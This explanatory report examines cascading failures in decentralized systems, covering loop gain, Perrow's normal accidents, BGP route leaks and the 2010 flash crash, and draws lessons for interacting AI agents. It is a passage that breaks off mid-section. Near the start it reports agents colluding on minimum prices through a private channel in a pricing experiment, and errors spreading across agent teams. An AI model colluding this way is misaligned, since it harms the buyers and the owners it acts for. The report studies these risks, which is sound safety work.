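# Cascading failures in decentralized automated systems and what they suggest about many interacting AI agents

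## What stability means for a system without a central controller

In a decentralized system, each part decides from local information, and no controller directs them all. In internet routing, for example, thousands of separately owned networks each choose where to send traffic next. Electronic markets and cloud services also consist largely of automated parts that react to what they can observe nearby. Whether such systems are stable depends a good deal on what "stable" means. They work most of the time, but occasionally one fails within minutes, as in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 or the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025.

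The question matters more now because AI agents have begun to act on one another's output. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that acts over several steps with little human direction. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) expect a new economic layer to arise, without anyone planning it, in which agents transact "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". In *Who governs the swarm?*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli (2026) expects agents with different owners to negotiate prices, make bookings and decide which applications reach a shortlist, mostly without a person seeing the exchange. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic thinks it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes interactions between agents go well.

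Testing each agent separately is not enough to predict how a population of them will behave. An unchecked error can spread from agent to agent, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The term refers to an agent system's resilience against failures caused by interaction, such as feedback loops and cascades. The report lists this principle among the most recently developed.

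### Settling, recovering and containing damage

People use "stable" for at least three properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

A system settles if its parts, left undisturbed, reach a state in which they stop changing what they do. This can happen with nobody in charge. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 1,000 agents each chose between two meaningless options. The agents began to agree, even though there was no right answer and no reward for agreeing. Other systems never settle. Blockchain News, summarising Anthropic's advice to developers in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), describes agents that share a store of information and keep responding to each other's updates without converging, while the cost grows for as long as they run. The suggested remedy is a time limit, or a rule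 that ends the work once the changes become small enough.

A system can settle into a state that is bad for some of the people it affects. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as competing sellers and had a private channel. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, a steady state that was bad for buyers.

A system recovers if it returns to its settled state after a disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl and a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl are both at rest, but only the first rolls back after a push. Even that marble will leave the bowl if the push is hard enough, so a system can recover only from disturbances up to some size.

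The remaining property is containment, which means that damage stays near where it began. Containment often fails among AI agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) studied teams of agents built on language models, planting an error in each team and tracking the share of agents whose output incorporated or relied on it. The error reached every agent in five of the six software frameworks tested, including set-ups in which some agents were explicitly assigned to review the work. Where agents worked in a chain, the error advanced one step at a time.

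How the parts of a system are connected greatly affects its stability. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, cites experiments in which teams writing to a shared pool were the most vulnerable to spreading errors, while decentralized teams absorbed local errors before they spread. So lacking a central controller does not in itself make a system unstable. Stability may depend more on what all the parts read from and how directly they act on it.

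City traffic can have some of these properties without the others. Commuters settle into routes and departure times without anyone assigning them. A crash at rush hour can still jam half the city, which is a failure of containment, but the roads are clear again by midnight. The network would look stable to someone who judged it by the next morning's traffic, even if the jam had delayed an ambulance.

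### Loop gain

Whether a system recovers from a disturbance depends on how its parts respond and how their responses affect the disturbance. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that strengthens or weakens the change that started it. For example, a fall in a share price may lead some holders to sell, which lowers the price further.

Loop gain, written g, is the size of the change that returns after one trip round the loop, divided by the original change. Start with a disturbance x. After one trip a further change of gx arrives, after another trip g²x, and so on. When g lies between 0 and 1 the additions shrink, and the total approaches a limit:

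x + gx + g²x + g³x + … = x / (1 − g)

This is a geometric series, and it is certain to converge when the gain has a magnitude below 1. At a gain of exactly 1, every trip adds another x, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each addition is larger than the one before. *Conservation-Based Feedback-Circuit Decomposition for Linear Forced Systems* (2026) uses the same convergence condition for feedback in linear systems generally.

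The table gives the accumulated total for three gains, starting from a disturbance of 100. The units could be dollars of selling or failed requests to a server.

| Loop gain | After 1 trip | After 10 trips | After 50 trips | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 686 | 995 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 210 | 1,853 | 128,130 | no limit |

For g = 1.1 the formula would return −1,000, a number with no meaning here, because the series has no finite sum.

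In the first column of totals, after one trip, a loop that will stop at 1,000 and a loop that will never stop differ by only 20, so an observer can hardly distinguish them early on. Small changes in gain also matter far more near 1 than elsewhere. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the final total from 200 to about 222, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 1,000 to 2,000. A system can therefore drift towards the threshold for a long time while ordinary disturbances still die away. The formula also omits how long each trip takes. Fifty trips take most of a year if each one waits for a weekly meeting, and less than a minute if programs complete one every second.

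In real loops, the gain changes with conditions, and growth eventually stops, if only because the sellers have nothing left to sell or every agent has already adopted the error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that feedback does not necessarily destabilize a system. Responses can dampen a disruption, and reinforcing effects can stay within bounds, so an analyst has to establish their direction and strength for the system in question. The paper also gives an example of a loop involving repairs, in which a communications failure hinders emergency coordination, which delays the repairs and prolongs the failure.

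Damping feedback follows the same formula with a negative g. *MAPK Cascades as Feedback Amplifiers* (2007), a paper on signalling inside living cells, gives the standard engineering version. If an amplifier multiplies its input by A, and a fraction F of the output is fed back against the input, the overall multiplier is A / (1 + AF). When AF is 9, the output is a tenth of what it would be without feedback. This assumes that the correction acts promptly. If it arrives late and in discrete steps, a correction larger than the error overshoots. With g = −1.1, a disturbance of 100 brings a response of −110, then one of +121.

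The gain depends less on the number of parts than on whether they respond alike. Correlated strategies are decision rules similar enough that their users act the same way at the same time. For example, when a motorway closes, drivers who follow the same navigation app all take the same exit and block the side road. Suppose each of 100 agents responds to a disturbance with a push one hundredth its size. If they all push in the same direction, the loop gain is 1 and the disturbance does not die out. If each pushes up or down at random, most of the pushes cancel, and the net effect is typically about a tenth of the original disturbance.

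### Cascades and common-cause failures

A cascade is a failure that spreads because one part's fault or reaction causes the next part's. In a common-cause failure, many parts fail at once because they share a fault, without passing it to one another. The fault usually comes from a shared dependency, which is a service, data source, model or piece of software that many otherwise separate parts rely on. For example, if every shop in a street takes card payments through the same company and that company's computers stop, none of the shops can take a card.

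A cascade and a common-cause failure can look identical from outside, since many parts stop working in both. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the other parts would still have failed if somebody had cut them off from the first one to fail. Isolating the parts would have stopped a cascade, but a common-cause failure would have happened anyway, and preventing it would have taken a different supplier or a different design.

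Work on AI agents makes the same distinction. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, lists "cascading reliability failures", in which a network of agents passes on and reinforces errors, separately from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes between bad behaviour that spreads among agents and bad behaviour triggered in all of them by a feature of their shared environment.

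In practice, shared faults and cascades make each other worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a cascade that starts when one agent accepts another's mistaken output as valid input. If both agents run on the same model, they probably share its blind spots, so the receiving agent is less likely to catch the mistake and stop it from spreading.

Experiments by Anthropic show how alike such agents can be. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a software project at the same time, 18 independently gave a new branch the same name. In another test, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or roughly one for every 20,000 requests. The agents' shared behavior started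 the congestion, and each agent's requests then made it worse for the others. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and developers, but it still expects them to resemble one another more than people do.

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* combines both kinds of failure in a fictional story. It begins with a minor bug at a provider on which many internet services depend. The services' agents start replacement servers at other cloud companies, whose own agents mistake the flood of requests for an attack and lock customers out. Firms switch to machines on their premises, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose blackouts. Every agent does what its owner wanted. The story is not evidence, but it resembles a kind of accident that the sociologist Charles Perrow described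 four decades ago.

### Perrow's normal accidents, and the reply

Perrow argued that no amount of care can make certain systems safe. He reached this view after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he traced the danger to two properties. The first, interactive complexity, means that the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The second, tight coupling, means that there is little slack between the parts, so a change in one rapidly changes others.

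Perrow argued that some part of any large system will eventually fail, through a design mistake, a poor procedure or a faulty supply. In a complex system, two or more small failures will at some point combine in a way that no designer expected. In a tightly coupled one, the effects spread before anyone can work out what is happening. He thought extra safeguards do not solve this, because they add parts that have their own interactions. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. Perrow concluded that society should perhaps do without such systems where they could also cause a catastrophe.

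Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that "normal" means the accident is an inevitable expression of the system's own character, not that it is frequent. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term for accidents that happen even though everyone tries hard to play safe. This excluded Chernobyl and also Fukushima, where the Japanese utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He thought that people had seen the 2008 financial crisis coming too. This narrow definition makes the theory hard to test. Investigators can find some negligence behind most disasters, and no run of safe years refutes the claim that an accident will come eventually.

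The best-known reply came from researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations: two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, utility grid management and firefighting teams. These seemed complex and tightly coupled, yet had few accidents. The researchers credited agreement that safety matters as much as performance, a culture of reliability among staff who had authority to act locally, constant learning from near misses, and plentiful backups.

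Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticised both camps. They argued that the safe organisations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Its staff also know nearly everything technical about their work, which rules out interactive complexity as Perrow defined it. Its record therefore supports Perrow's view that interactive complexity and tight coupling together cause accidents. But his pessimism rests on treating backups as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling, and they can limit harm without foreseeing its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

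Dulac and colleagues have the strongest argument here, and their position suits AI agents better than the other two. The high-reliability approach needs people who understand their system almost completely, and Anthropic concedes that "we know very little" about how agents behave in complex, real-world settings with many other agents. A designer can choose how tightly to couple a system without that knowledge. Perrow himself favoured networks of modules, in which the failure of one module does not bring down the next. Some developers already build agent systems this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes an Anthropic framework that limits how far agents can delegate work to further agents and how many can run at once, and a Tencent product that gives each agent its own operating system kernel, so that a crash in one does not take down others on the same machine. Such limits reduce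 speed and convenience, which are the usual reasons for coupling things tightly.

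## Internet routing: how independent networks settle on routes, and how a leaked route spreads

The networks that make up the internet belong to internet providers, companies, universities and other organisations. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach. A network needs no permission to join and gives no notice when it leaves, as APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) observes. (APNIC is the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

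BGP is a useful first case because researchers have worked out mathematically under what conditions it settles. In its best-known failures, routing does settle, but on the wrong routes, and the damage spreads far from where it began.

### How a network chooses a route

Internet addresses come in blocks called prefixes. The prefix 192.0.2.0/24, for example, covers the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. A larger number after the slash means a smaller block.

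The network that holds a prefix announces it to its neighbours. A neighbour that uses this route adds its own number to the list of networks along the way and announces the longer route to its own neighbours, which may do the same. A router that finds its own network already on the list discards the route, which prevents traffic from looping.

Operators control this process with rules they write for their own routers. Import rules determine which announced routes a network considers, and export rules determine which neighbours it announces its chosen route to. To choose a route, the router first compares local preference, a number that the operator assigns to each route and that is not shared with other networks. Path length matters only between routes with the same local preference, and further rules break any remaining tie. A university that buys service from two providers can therefore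 use the cheaper one even if its route crosses more networks.

### Preferences that never settle

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, asked whether private preferences of this kind always lead to a stable state, in which every network already has the best route its neighbours' current choices allow. Some sets of preferences have no stable state.

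Their example, BAD GADGET, has four networks, one of which only relays traffic between two of the others. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) uses a simpler ring of three networks with the same conflict. Networks A, B and C each have a direct link to the same destination, but A prefers to go through B, B through C, and C through A. Each accepts a neighbour's route only if the neighbour itself goes direct.

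Suppose all three start with their direct links and then reconsider one at a time. "Lost" marks a route that has just become unacceptable because the neighbour no longer uses its direct link.

| Step | Network that reconsiders | A's route | B's route | C's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | A | through B | direct | direct |
| 2 | B | through B (lost) | through C | direct |
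| 3 | A | direct | through C | direct |
| 4 | C | direct | through C (lost) | through A |
| 5 | B | direct | direct | through A |
| 6 | A | through B | direct | through A (lost) |
| 7 | C | through B | direct | direct |

Step 7 brings back the state after step 1, and the sequence can repeat forever. No order of moves can reach a stable state, because each network in this ring goes through its preferred neighbour when that neighbour goes direct, and goes direct otherwise. Direct and indirect routes would therefore have to alternate round the ring, which is impossible with three networks. A change at A comes back round the ring reversed and at full strength, like a disturbance in a feedback loop with a gain of −1.

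Two networks can settle into either of two stable states, in which one goes direct and the other goes through it. But if both switch away from their direct routes at the same moment, neither has a direct route for the other to use, so both switch back and can keep alternating. Whether they settle depends on the timing of their messages.

Griffin and colleagues call the general pattern a dispute wheel. It is a circle of networks, each with its own route to the destination. Each network could also go to the next network in the circle and use that network's route, and it ranks this option at least as high as its own route. They proved that if no dispute wheel exists, there is exactly one stable state. The routers reach it regardless of the order in which they process messages, and the guarantee still holds if any links fail. A dispute wheel does not always cause trouble. One of their examples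 contains a wheel but has a single stable state, which its routers may reach quickly or only after oscillating for a long time.

Dispute wheels cannot arise if networks never prefer a costlier route to a cheaper one and every link has a positive cost. Write Q₁ for the cost of the first network's own route, and R₁ for the cost of travelling from it to the second network. For a wheel of three networks, the definition requires

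R₁ + Q₂ ≤ Q₁,  R₂ + Q₃ ≤ Q₂,  R₃ + Q₁ ≤ Q₃

Adding the three lines cancels every Q and leaves R₁ + R₂ + R₃ ≤ 0, which is impossible when all costs are positive. The same argument works for a wheel of any size. BGP lacks this guarantee because operators can rank routes however they like.

Checking every network's preferences in advance would not be a practical substitute. Operators rarely publish them in full, and deciding whether a stable state exists is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast on every large case. A system that passed the check could also become unstable later if a link failed. Griffin and colleagues made BAD GADGET stable by adding one link, which the fourth network uses in preference to its other routes. If that link fails, the routes begin to oscillate because of a conflict between preferences that was already present but did not show during normal operation.

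### Why business relationships keep routing stable

Gao and Rexford found conditions that each network can meet without seeing anyone else's preferences. They start from the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while two peers exchange traffic between their respective customers free of charge. Convergence is certain if three things hold:

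- Each network prefers every route learned from a customer to every route learned from a peer or a provider.
- Each network passes routes learned from a peer or a provider only to its customers. It may pass its own routes and its customers' routes to everyone.
- No network is a provider, directly or through a chain of contracts, to one of its own providers.

The proof follows a route up the hierarchy and then down. The network that holds the prefix announces it to its providers, which announce it to theirs. Because the customer-provider contracts form no cycles, the networks can be ordered so that every customer comes before its providers. When the proof reaches a network in this order, its customers' choices are already final. If a customer offers a route, the network takes it, and nothing its peers or providers do later can change that choice. The remaining networks have no customer route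 and must use a peer or a provider. The proof takes these from the top down, so each one's providers have already made their final choices. Its peers cannot change its choice either, because a peer without a customer route has no route it may pass to another peer. The argument still holds after any network or link disappears.

The ring of three breaks these conditions. In Gao and Rexford's version, one network could deliver traffic directly to a paying customer but prefers to send it through a provider it has to pay. If the destination were a customer of all three networks, they could prefer routes through one another and still obey the preference condition only if each network's preferred neighbour was also its customer. The contracts would then form a circle, which the hierarchy condition forbids.

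Operators have financial reasons to meet all three conditions. A network does not pay its customers to carry traffic, so it gains by using customer routes where it can. *Flexsealing BGP Against Route Leaks* (2020) explains the export condition by noting that a customer that passed routes between two of its providers would carry their traffic at its own expense. The hierarchy arises because buyers usually choose a provider with a larger network than their own. A city network buys from a regional one, which buys from a national one, and the national network is very unlikely to buy from the city network.

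Gao and Rexford suggested in 2001 that these incentives may explain why operators had not seen permanent oscillation of this sort. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong had also reported, in the earlier *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols*, that it seemed never to have happened in practice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because routes did fluctuate, and in 2002 Griffin and colleagues could not say whether conflicting preferences had caused any of the instability that others had measured. They also noted that a company that owns several networks may have no commercial reason to treat them as separate businesses. Shao and Gao add, in *Policy-rich interdomain routing with local coordination*, that the internet has changed from a hierarchy into something more like a mesh, with many usable paths that the original conditions leave idle. Even so, ordinary self-interest seems to have provided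 most of the coordination that would otherwise have required a central controller.

### How a leak spreads

A route leak is the passing on of a route to networks that should not have received it. It typically breaks the export condition: a network takes a route from a peer or a provider and announces it to another peer or provider. BGP in its basic form does not prevent this. According to Cloudflare's *BGP Role model*, each network has historically had to implement the rule on its own. (Cloudflare is a company that delivers and protects websites for their owners.)

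After a leak, routing usually still settles within minutes, but on routes that cannot carry the traffic. The preference condition, which helps guarantee convergence, makes this worse. If a customer leaks a route to its provider, the provider treats it as a customer route, prefers it to the correct one and can announce it to all its neighbors.

On 1 April 2025, Voxility, a company that protects networks against floods of malicious traffic, leaked more than 30,000 routes to its provider Lumen for up to 20 minutes. *Beyond Their Intended Scope* (Madory, 2025) traces one of them. A research and education network in California normally reached an Australian telecoms company through Lumen's connection in San Jose. During the leak, Lumen switched to Voxility's route because it came from a customer and was also shorter, and the path then ran through Bucharest. GTT, another large network, then took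 leaked routes from Lumen because they were shorter than its own. If Lumen had refused the leaked routes, GTT would have kept its existing ones, so this was a cascade rather than a common-cause failure.

Madory found that, as in many earlier leaks, networks dropped more of the traffic than they delivered by the wrong path, probably because some link on the way could not carry the load. A router choosing between BGP routes compares preference and path length, not how busy the links are, so congestion did not make routers less likely to choose the leaked routes.

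### Cloudflare's leak of 22 January 2026

Cloudflare caused a leak of its own while removing a few announcements it no longer needed, according to the company's account in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026). Cloudflare had been sending some traffic for its Bogotá data centre through Miami, and upgrades had made the detour unnecessary. So engineers changed the program that writes the routers' rules to stop Miami from announcing Bogotá's prefixes.

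The export rules accepted a route if it was internal and appeared on a list of Bogotá's prefixes. The change deleted the list from each rule and left the rest in place. The engineers had meant to narrow the rules, but deleting the list widened them to accept every internal route.

"Internal" was also broader than it appeared, because on these routers it matches any route that one Cloudflare router has learned from another, including routes that originally came from other companies. The rules now accepted every IPv6 prefix that Cloudflare shared across its own backbone, and the Miami router announced them all to its neighbours. The leak affected only IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. Data from public route collectors, which record announcements from many networks, shows for example that Cloudflare took routes from its peer Meta and announced them to its provider Lumen.

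The change entered Cloudflare's code at 19:52 UTC. At 20:25 the automation ran on the Miami router and the leak began. The network team started investigating at 20:40, 15 minutes into the leak. At 20:50 an operator undid the change by hand, ending the leak after 25 minutes, and paused the automation so it could not reapply the change.

Traffic for other companies' networks flowed into Miami and congested Cloudflare's link between Miami and Atlanta, delaying or losing some of the traffic of Cloudflare's own customers. Firewall filters on the routers were designed to accept only traffic for Cloudflare and its customers. They worked as intended and discarded much of the other traffic, at a peak of about 12 gigabits per second, so it never reached the networks whose routes had leaked.

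Only one router had the faulty rules, but the harm reached other companies because their neighbours' routers accepted the routes it announced. Afterwards, Cloudflare planned to tag routes by origin so that its export rules would reject any learned from a peer or a provider. It also planned to have software check for empty or faulty rules before they reach a router. The software check addresses this particular mistake, while tagging would also catch unforeseen mistakes. Cloudflare had reason to want the broader protection because a very similar error had caused an outage there in 2020.

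### The leak through Verizon in June 2019

An earlier leak, on 24 June 2019, also began with automation but did more damage and was harder to stop. Traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon and others began flowing through a small company in Pennsylvania. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* describes how it happened.

DQE Communications, an internet provider in Pennsylvania, used a route optimiser made by Noction. The program split prefixes into smaller ones so that DQE could steer traffic more finely inside its own network. It split one of Cloudflare's blocks, 104.20.0.0/20, into two /21 blocks, which DQE announced to a customer, the metals company Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny then violated the export condition by passing them to its other provider, Verizon. Verizon accepted them and announced them to the rest of the internet.

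The split made the leak far more powerful. Routers always send traffic along the route for the smallest block that contains its destination, regardless of preference or path length. Even a network with a short, cheap route to Cloudflare's full block would follow the leaked route to half of it. By contrast, the leaks of 2025 and 2026 almost entirely involved blocks of the normal size, so the leaked routes had to compete with the correct ones.

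Neither DQE nor Allegheny had the capacity for this traffic. At worst, Cloudflare lost about 15% of its traffic worldwide. Cloudflare's *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (2019) dates the leak from 10:34 to 12:38 UTC, about two hours, against 25 minutes in 2026. The 2026 leak was shorter partly because the company that noticed it also controlled the router. In 2019 Cloudflare's engineers had to email and phone strangers early in the American morning until they reached someone at DQE who could stop the announcements. Verizon had not replied more than eight hours after the leak began.

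Verizon could have stopped the leak with protections that were already common. One is a limit on the number of prefixes a neighbour may announce. If the neighbour exceeds the limit, the router closes the connection, like a circuit breaker, without having to check which routes are correct. Another is origin validation, in which the holder of a prefix publishes a signed record stating which network may announce it and how small the announced blocks may be. Other networks discard announcements that contradict the record. Cloudflare's records allowed nothing smaller than a /20, so both halves would have failed the check.

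Origin validation has since spread widely. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) reports that signed records covered 70% of routes in October 2026, up from 54% a year earlier. Origin validation works well against some leaks. When the American internet provider Cox leaked 4,651 routes in May 2025, all but seven contradicted a signed record, and APNIC found that the leak went unnoticed in many parts of the internet. But origin validation could not have stopped the Voxility leak and would not catch the Meta routes that Cloudflare leaked in 2026, because in both cases the announcement named the right origin and the mistake was further along the path.

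### Route flap damping, a safeguard that slowed recovery

Safeguards can also interfere with the process they protect. In the 1990s, faulty links and misconfigured routers made some routes appear and disappear constantly, and routers had trouble keeping up. Engineers introduced route flap damping, which makes routers temporarily ignore a route that changes too often. One goal of the method, as specified in *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), was to avoid making generally well-behaved routes take longer to settle.

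*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that damping could fall far short of this goal. A router keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. By default, Cisco's routers add 1,000 points for a withdrawal and 500 for a change of path, and they halve the score every 15 minutes. The router stops using a route when its score rises above 2,000 and resumes only when the score falls below 750.

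The trouble comes from how BGP reacts when a route is withdrawn. Suppose five networks all connect to one another, and a sixth, X, connects only to network 5. Network 1 holds the destination and withdraws its route once. The other four still have routes through one another, but these all depend on the route that network 1 withdrew. The four networks try these routes one after another until none is left. During this search, network 5 sends X three replacement routes and then a withdrawal. X's score rises to 3 × 500 + 1,000 = 2,500, less a little for the time that has passed.

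That is above the threshold, so X now ignores the route. If network 1 comes back a moment later, X still cannot reach it even though the link works, because X has no other path. A score of 2,500 takes about 26 minutes to fall to 750. Under the stricter settings that European operators then recommended, a single withdrawal and return could cut off a route for up to an hour. Mao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network of four real Cisco and Juniper routers.

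The damping rule counts route changes, and a healthy search for a new path produces many of them. A later study by Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping works as intended only when a route flaps persistently. After a few flaps, it lengthens the delay before routes settle. Damping also doesn't resolve conflicts such as BAD GADGET. Griffin and colleagues pointed out that it would only slow the oscillation, while giving operators too little information to find the cause.

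Perrow had this sort of interaction in mind when he warned about added safeguards, but it does not support his general pessimism about them. Mao and colleagues proposed a version of damping that ignores the series of progressively worse routes that typically follows a withdrawal, and it removed the problem in every network layout they simulated. Researchers have also looked for similar side effects from the signed records behind origin validation. Quinzi reports that routing updates connected with these records roughly doubled in the latest period studied but were still negligible compared with BGP's normal activity.

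### Enforcing the export condition

Two newer safeguards deal with leaks in which the origin is correct. The first, a standard called RFC 9234, builds the export condition into BGP itself. Operators tell their routers whether each neighbour is a customer, a provider or a peer, and routes that should go only to customers carry an "Only to Customer" mark. If a provider receives a marked route from a customer, the route has leaked and the provider can reject it. Lumen could have done so immediately in the Voxility case.

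The mark also protects a network from its own mistakes, because a router that follows the standard will not send a marked route to a peer or a provider, even if a faulty export rule allows it. Herdes and Strickx describe the standard as the only way to prevent leaks at their source without depending on each network's routing rules. In January 2026, Cloudflare was preparing to use the standard and was still checking how well router manufacturers had implemented it.

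The other safeguard, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), lets a network publish a signed list of its providers. APNIC (2026) explains how this exposes a leak. Suppose network 1 lists network 5 as its only provider. Network 2 learns a route from network 1 and wrongly passes it up to its own provider, network 3. The route would be legitimate only if network 2 were a provider of network 1. Network 3 checks network 1's list, does not find network 2 and rejects the route. If network 3 does not check, a network further along may still detect the leak. Similarly, if Meta had published a list that did not include Cloudflare, Lumen could have used it to reject the Meta routes leaked from Miami.

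The number of networks publishing these lists is growing quickly from a very low base. In early 2026 about 0.5% of networks had one, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). By 16 November, 4,136 networks had lists, with about 90 more appearing in a week (Zhang, *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, 2026). The technical specification was still a draft in July (Snijders, Azimov and colleagues, *A Profile for Autonomous System Provider Authorization*, 2026). At that time three of the five regional registries let their members publish lists, and APNIC expected the other two to follow by the end of the year.

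The count is a poor measure of protection, because some networks matter far more than others. Seventy of the networks in Zhang's data declare that they have no provider. Seven of these are large carriers that each appear on paths to about 80% of all prefixes, so their declarations can expose many leaks. Another 53 of the 70 appear on no path. Of the 15 networks that others most often name as their provider, nine publish no list, including Lumen and Hurricane Electric. For their customers, the records cover the step up to the provider but not the step beyond it. Routers do not reject a route because a record is missing, so networks can adopt ASPA one at a time, but leaks can pass undetected where records are missing.

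Publishing a list helps only if other networks check it, and in July 2026 APNIC still observed little checking on the public internet. Some router software supported checking well, but several commercial manufacturers had not finished their versions. For now, stopping a leak like Cloudflare's depends mainly on the filters each operator writes and on how quickly somebody notices a faulty one.

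## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a program was selling stock index futures at a pace set by how much everyone else was trading. It did not adjust for price, just as internet routers do not adjust for congestion. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of it in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). No economic news explained the fall or the recovery.

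### Futures, market makers and fast traders

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies, or about $55,000 at the time. Investors who own shares and fear a fall can sell E-minis so that a gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares. The E-mini trades only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), while SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the same index, trades on the stock exchanges. Arbitrageurs keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

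Buyers and sellers who are willing to wait leave orders in a list called the order book. Someone who wants to sell immediately sells to the highest-priced buy order in the book, then the next highest, and so on. A market has high liquidity if it can absorb immediate orders without a large change in price.

Sellers and buyers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers buy from sellers and sell to buyers a little later, and they try to hold very little in the meantime. High-frequency traders do much the same with computers, within seconds or less. No rule in the E-mini market required any of them to keep buying when prices fell.

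### Thirteen minutes down and twenty-one minutes up

The staffs of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), completed the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. The table combines that account with prices from the trading records. All times are p.m. Eastern.

| Time | E-mini price | Event |
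|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:40 | about 1,113 | The steep part of the fall is about to begin |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070, then 1,062 | Buy orders are running out |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056 | The exchange's system pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 2:51 | rising | The program finishes |
| 3:06 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back where it started |

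Fear of a Greek default had already pushed share prices down that day, and buy orders were thinning. At 2:32 the company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, began using a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out, the company could have arranged one large block trade, given the job to a broker or had its own trader manage the sale. In an earlier sale, it had combined manual trading with programs that considered price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

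High-frequency traders, other short-term traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs sold SPY or individual shares at the same time, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. The price fell by little more than 1% in eight minutes. But after several minutes the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, calling the result "hot potato volume". Trading was heavy, but few buyers were willing to hold a contract for more than a few seconds.

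By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The last six points of the fall took about five milliseconds and involved roughly 400 contracts. These were sold through stop orders, instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level.

The next trade would have taken place 6.5 points lower. CME's circuit breaker allowed a jump of at most 6, so it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. The price began to climb rapidly five seconds after trading resumed.

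The program had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, an average of about 2,600 a minute. After the pause, it sold the other 40,000 in about five and a half minutes, more than 7,000 a minute, but the price rose. Fast selling was therefore not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned.

Some individual shares traded at extreme prices after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. These prices came from placeholder orders. Market makers had to show some price, so they had entered orders far from the market price, where they did not expect anyone to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

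### A loop through trading volume

The program sold faster when trading volume rose, and its own sales added to that volume. An illustrative model shows how strong this feedback loop could become, but it uses invented resale numbers and does not reconstruct the day's events.

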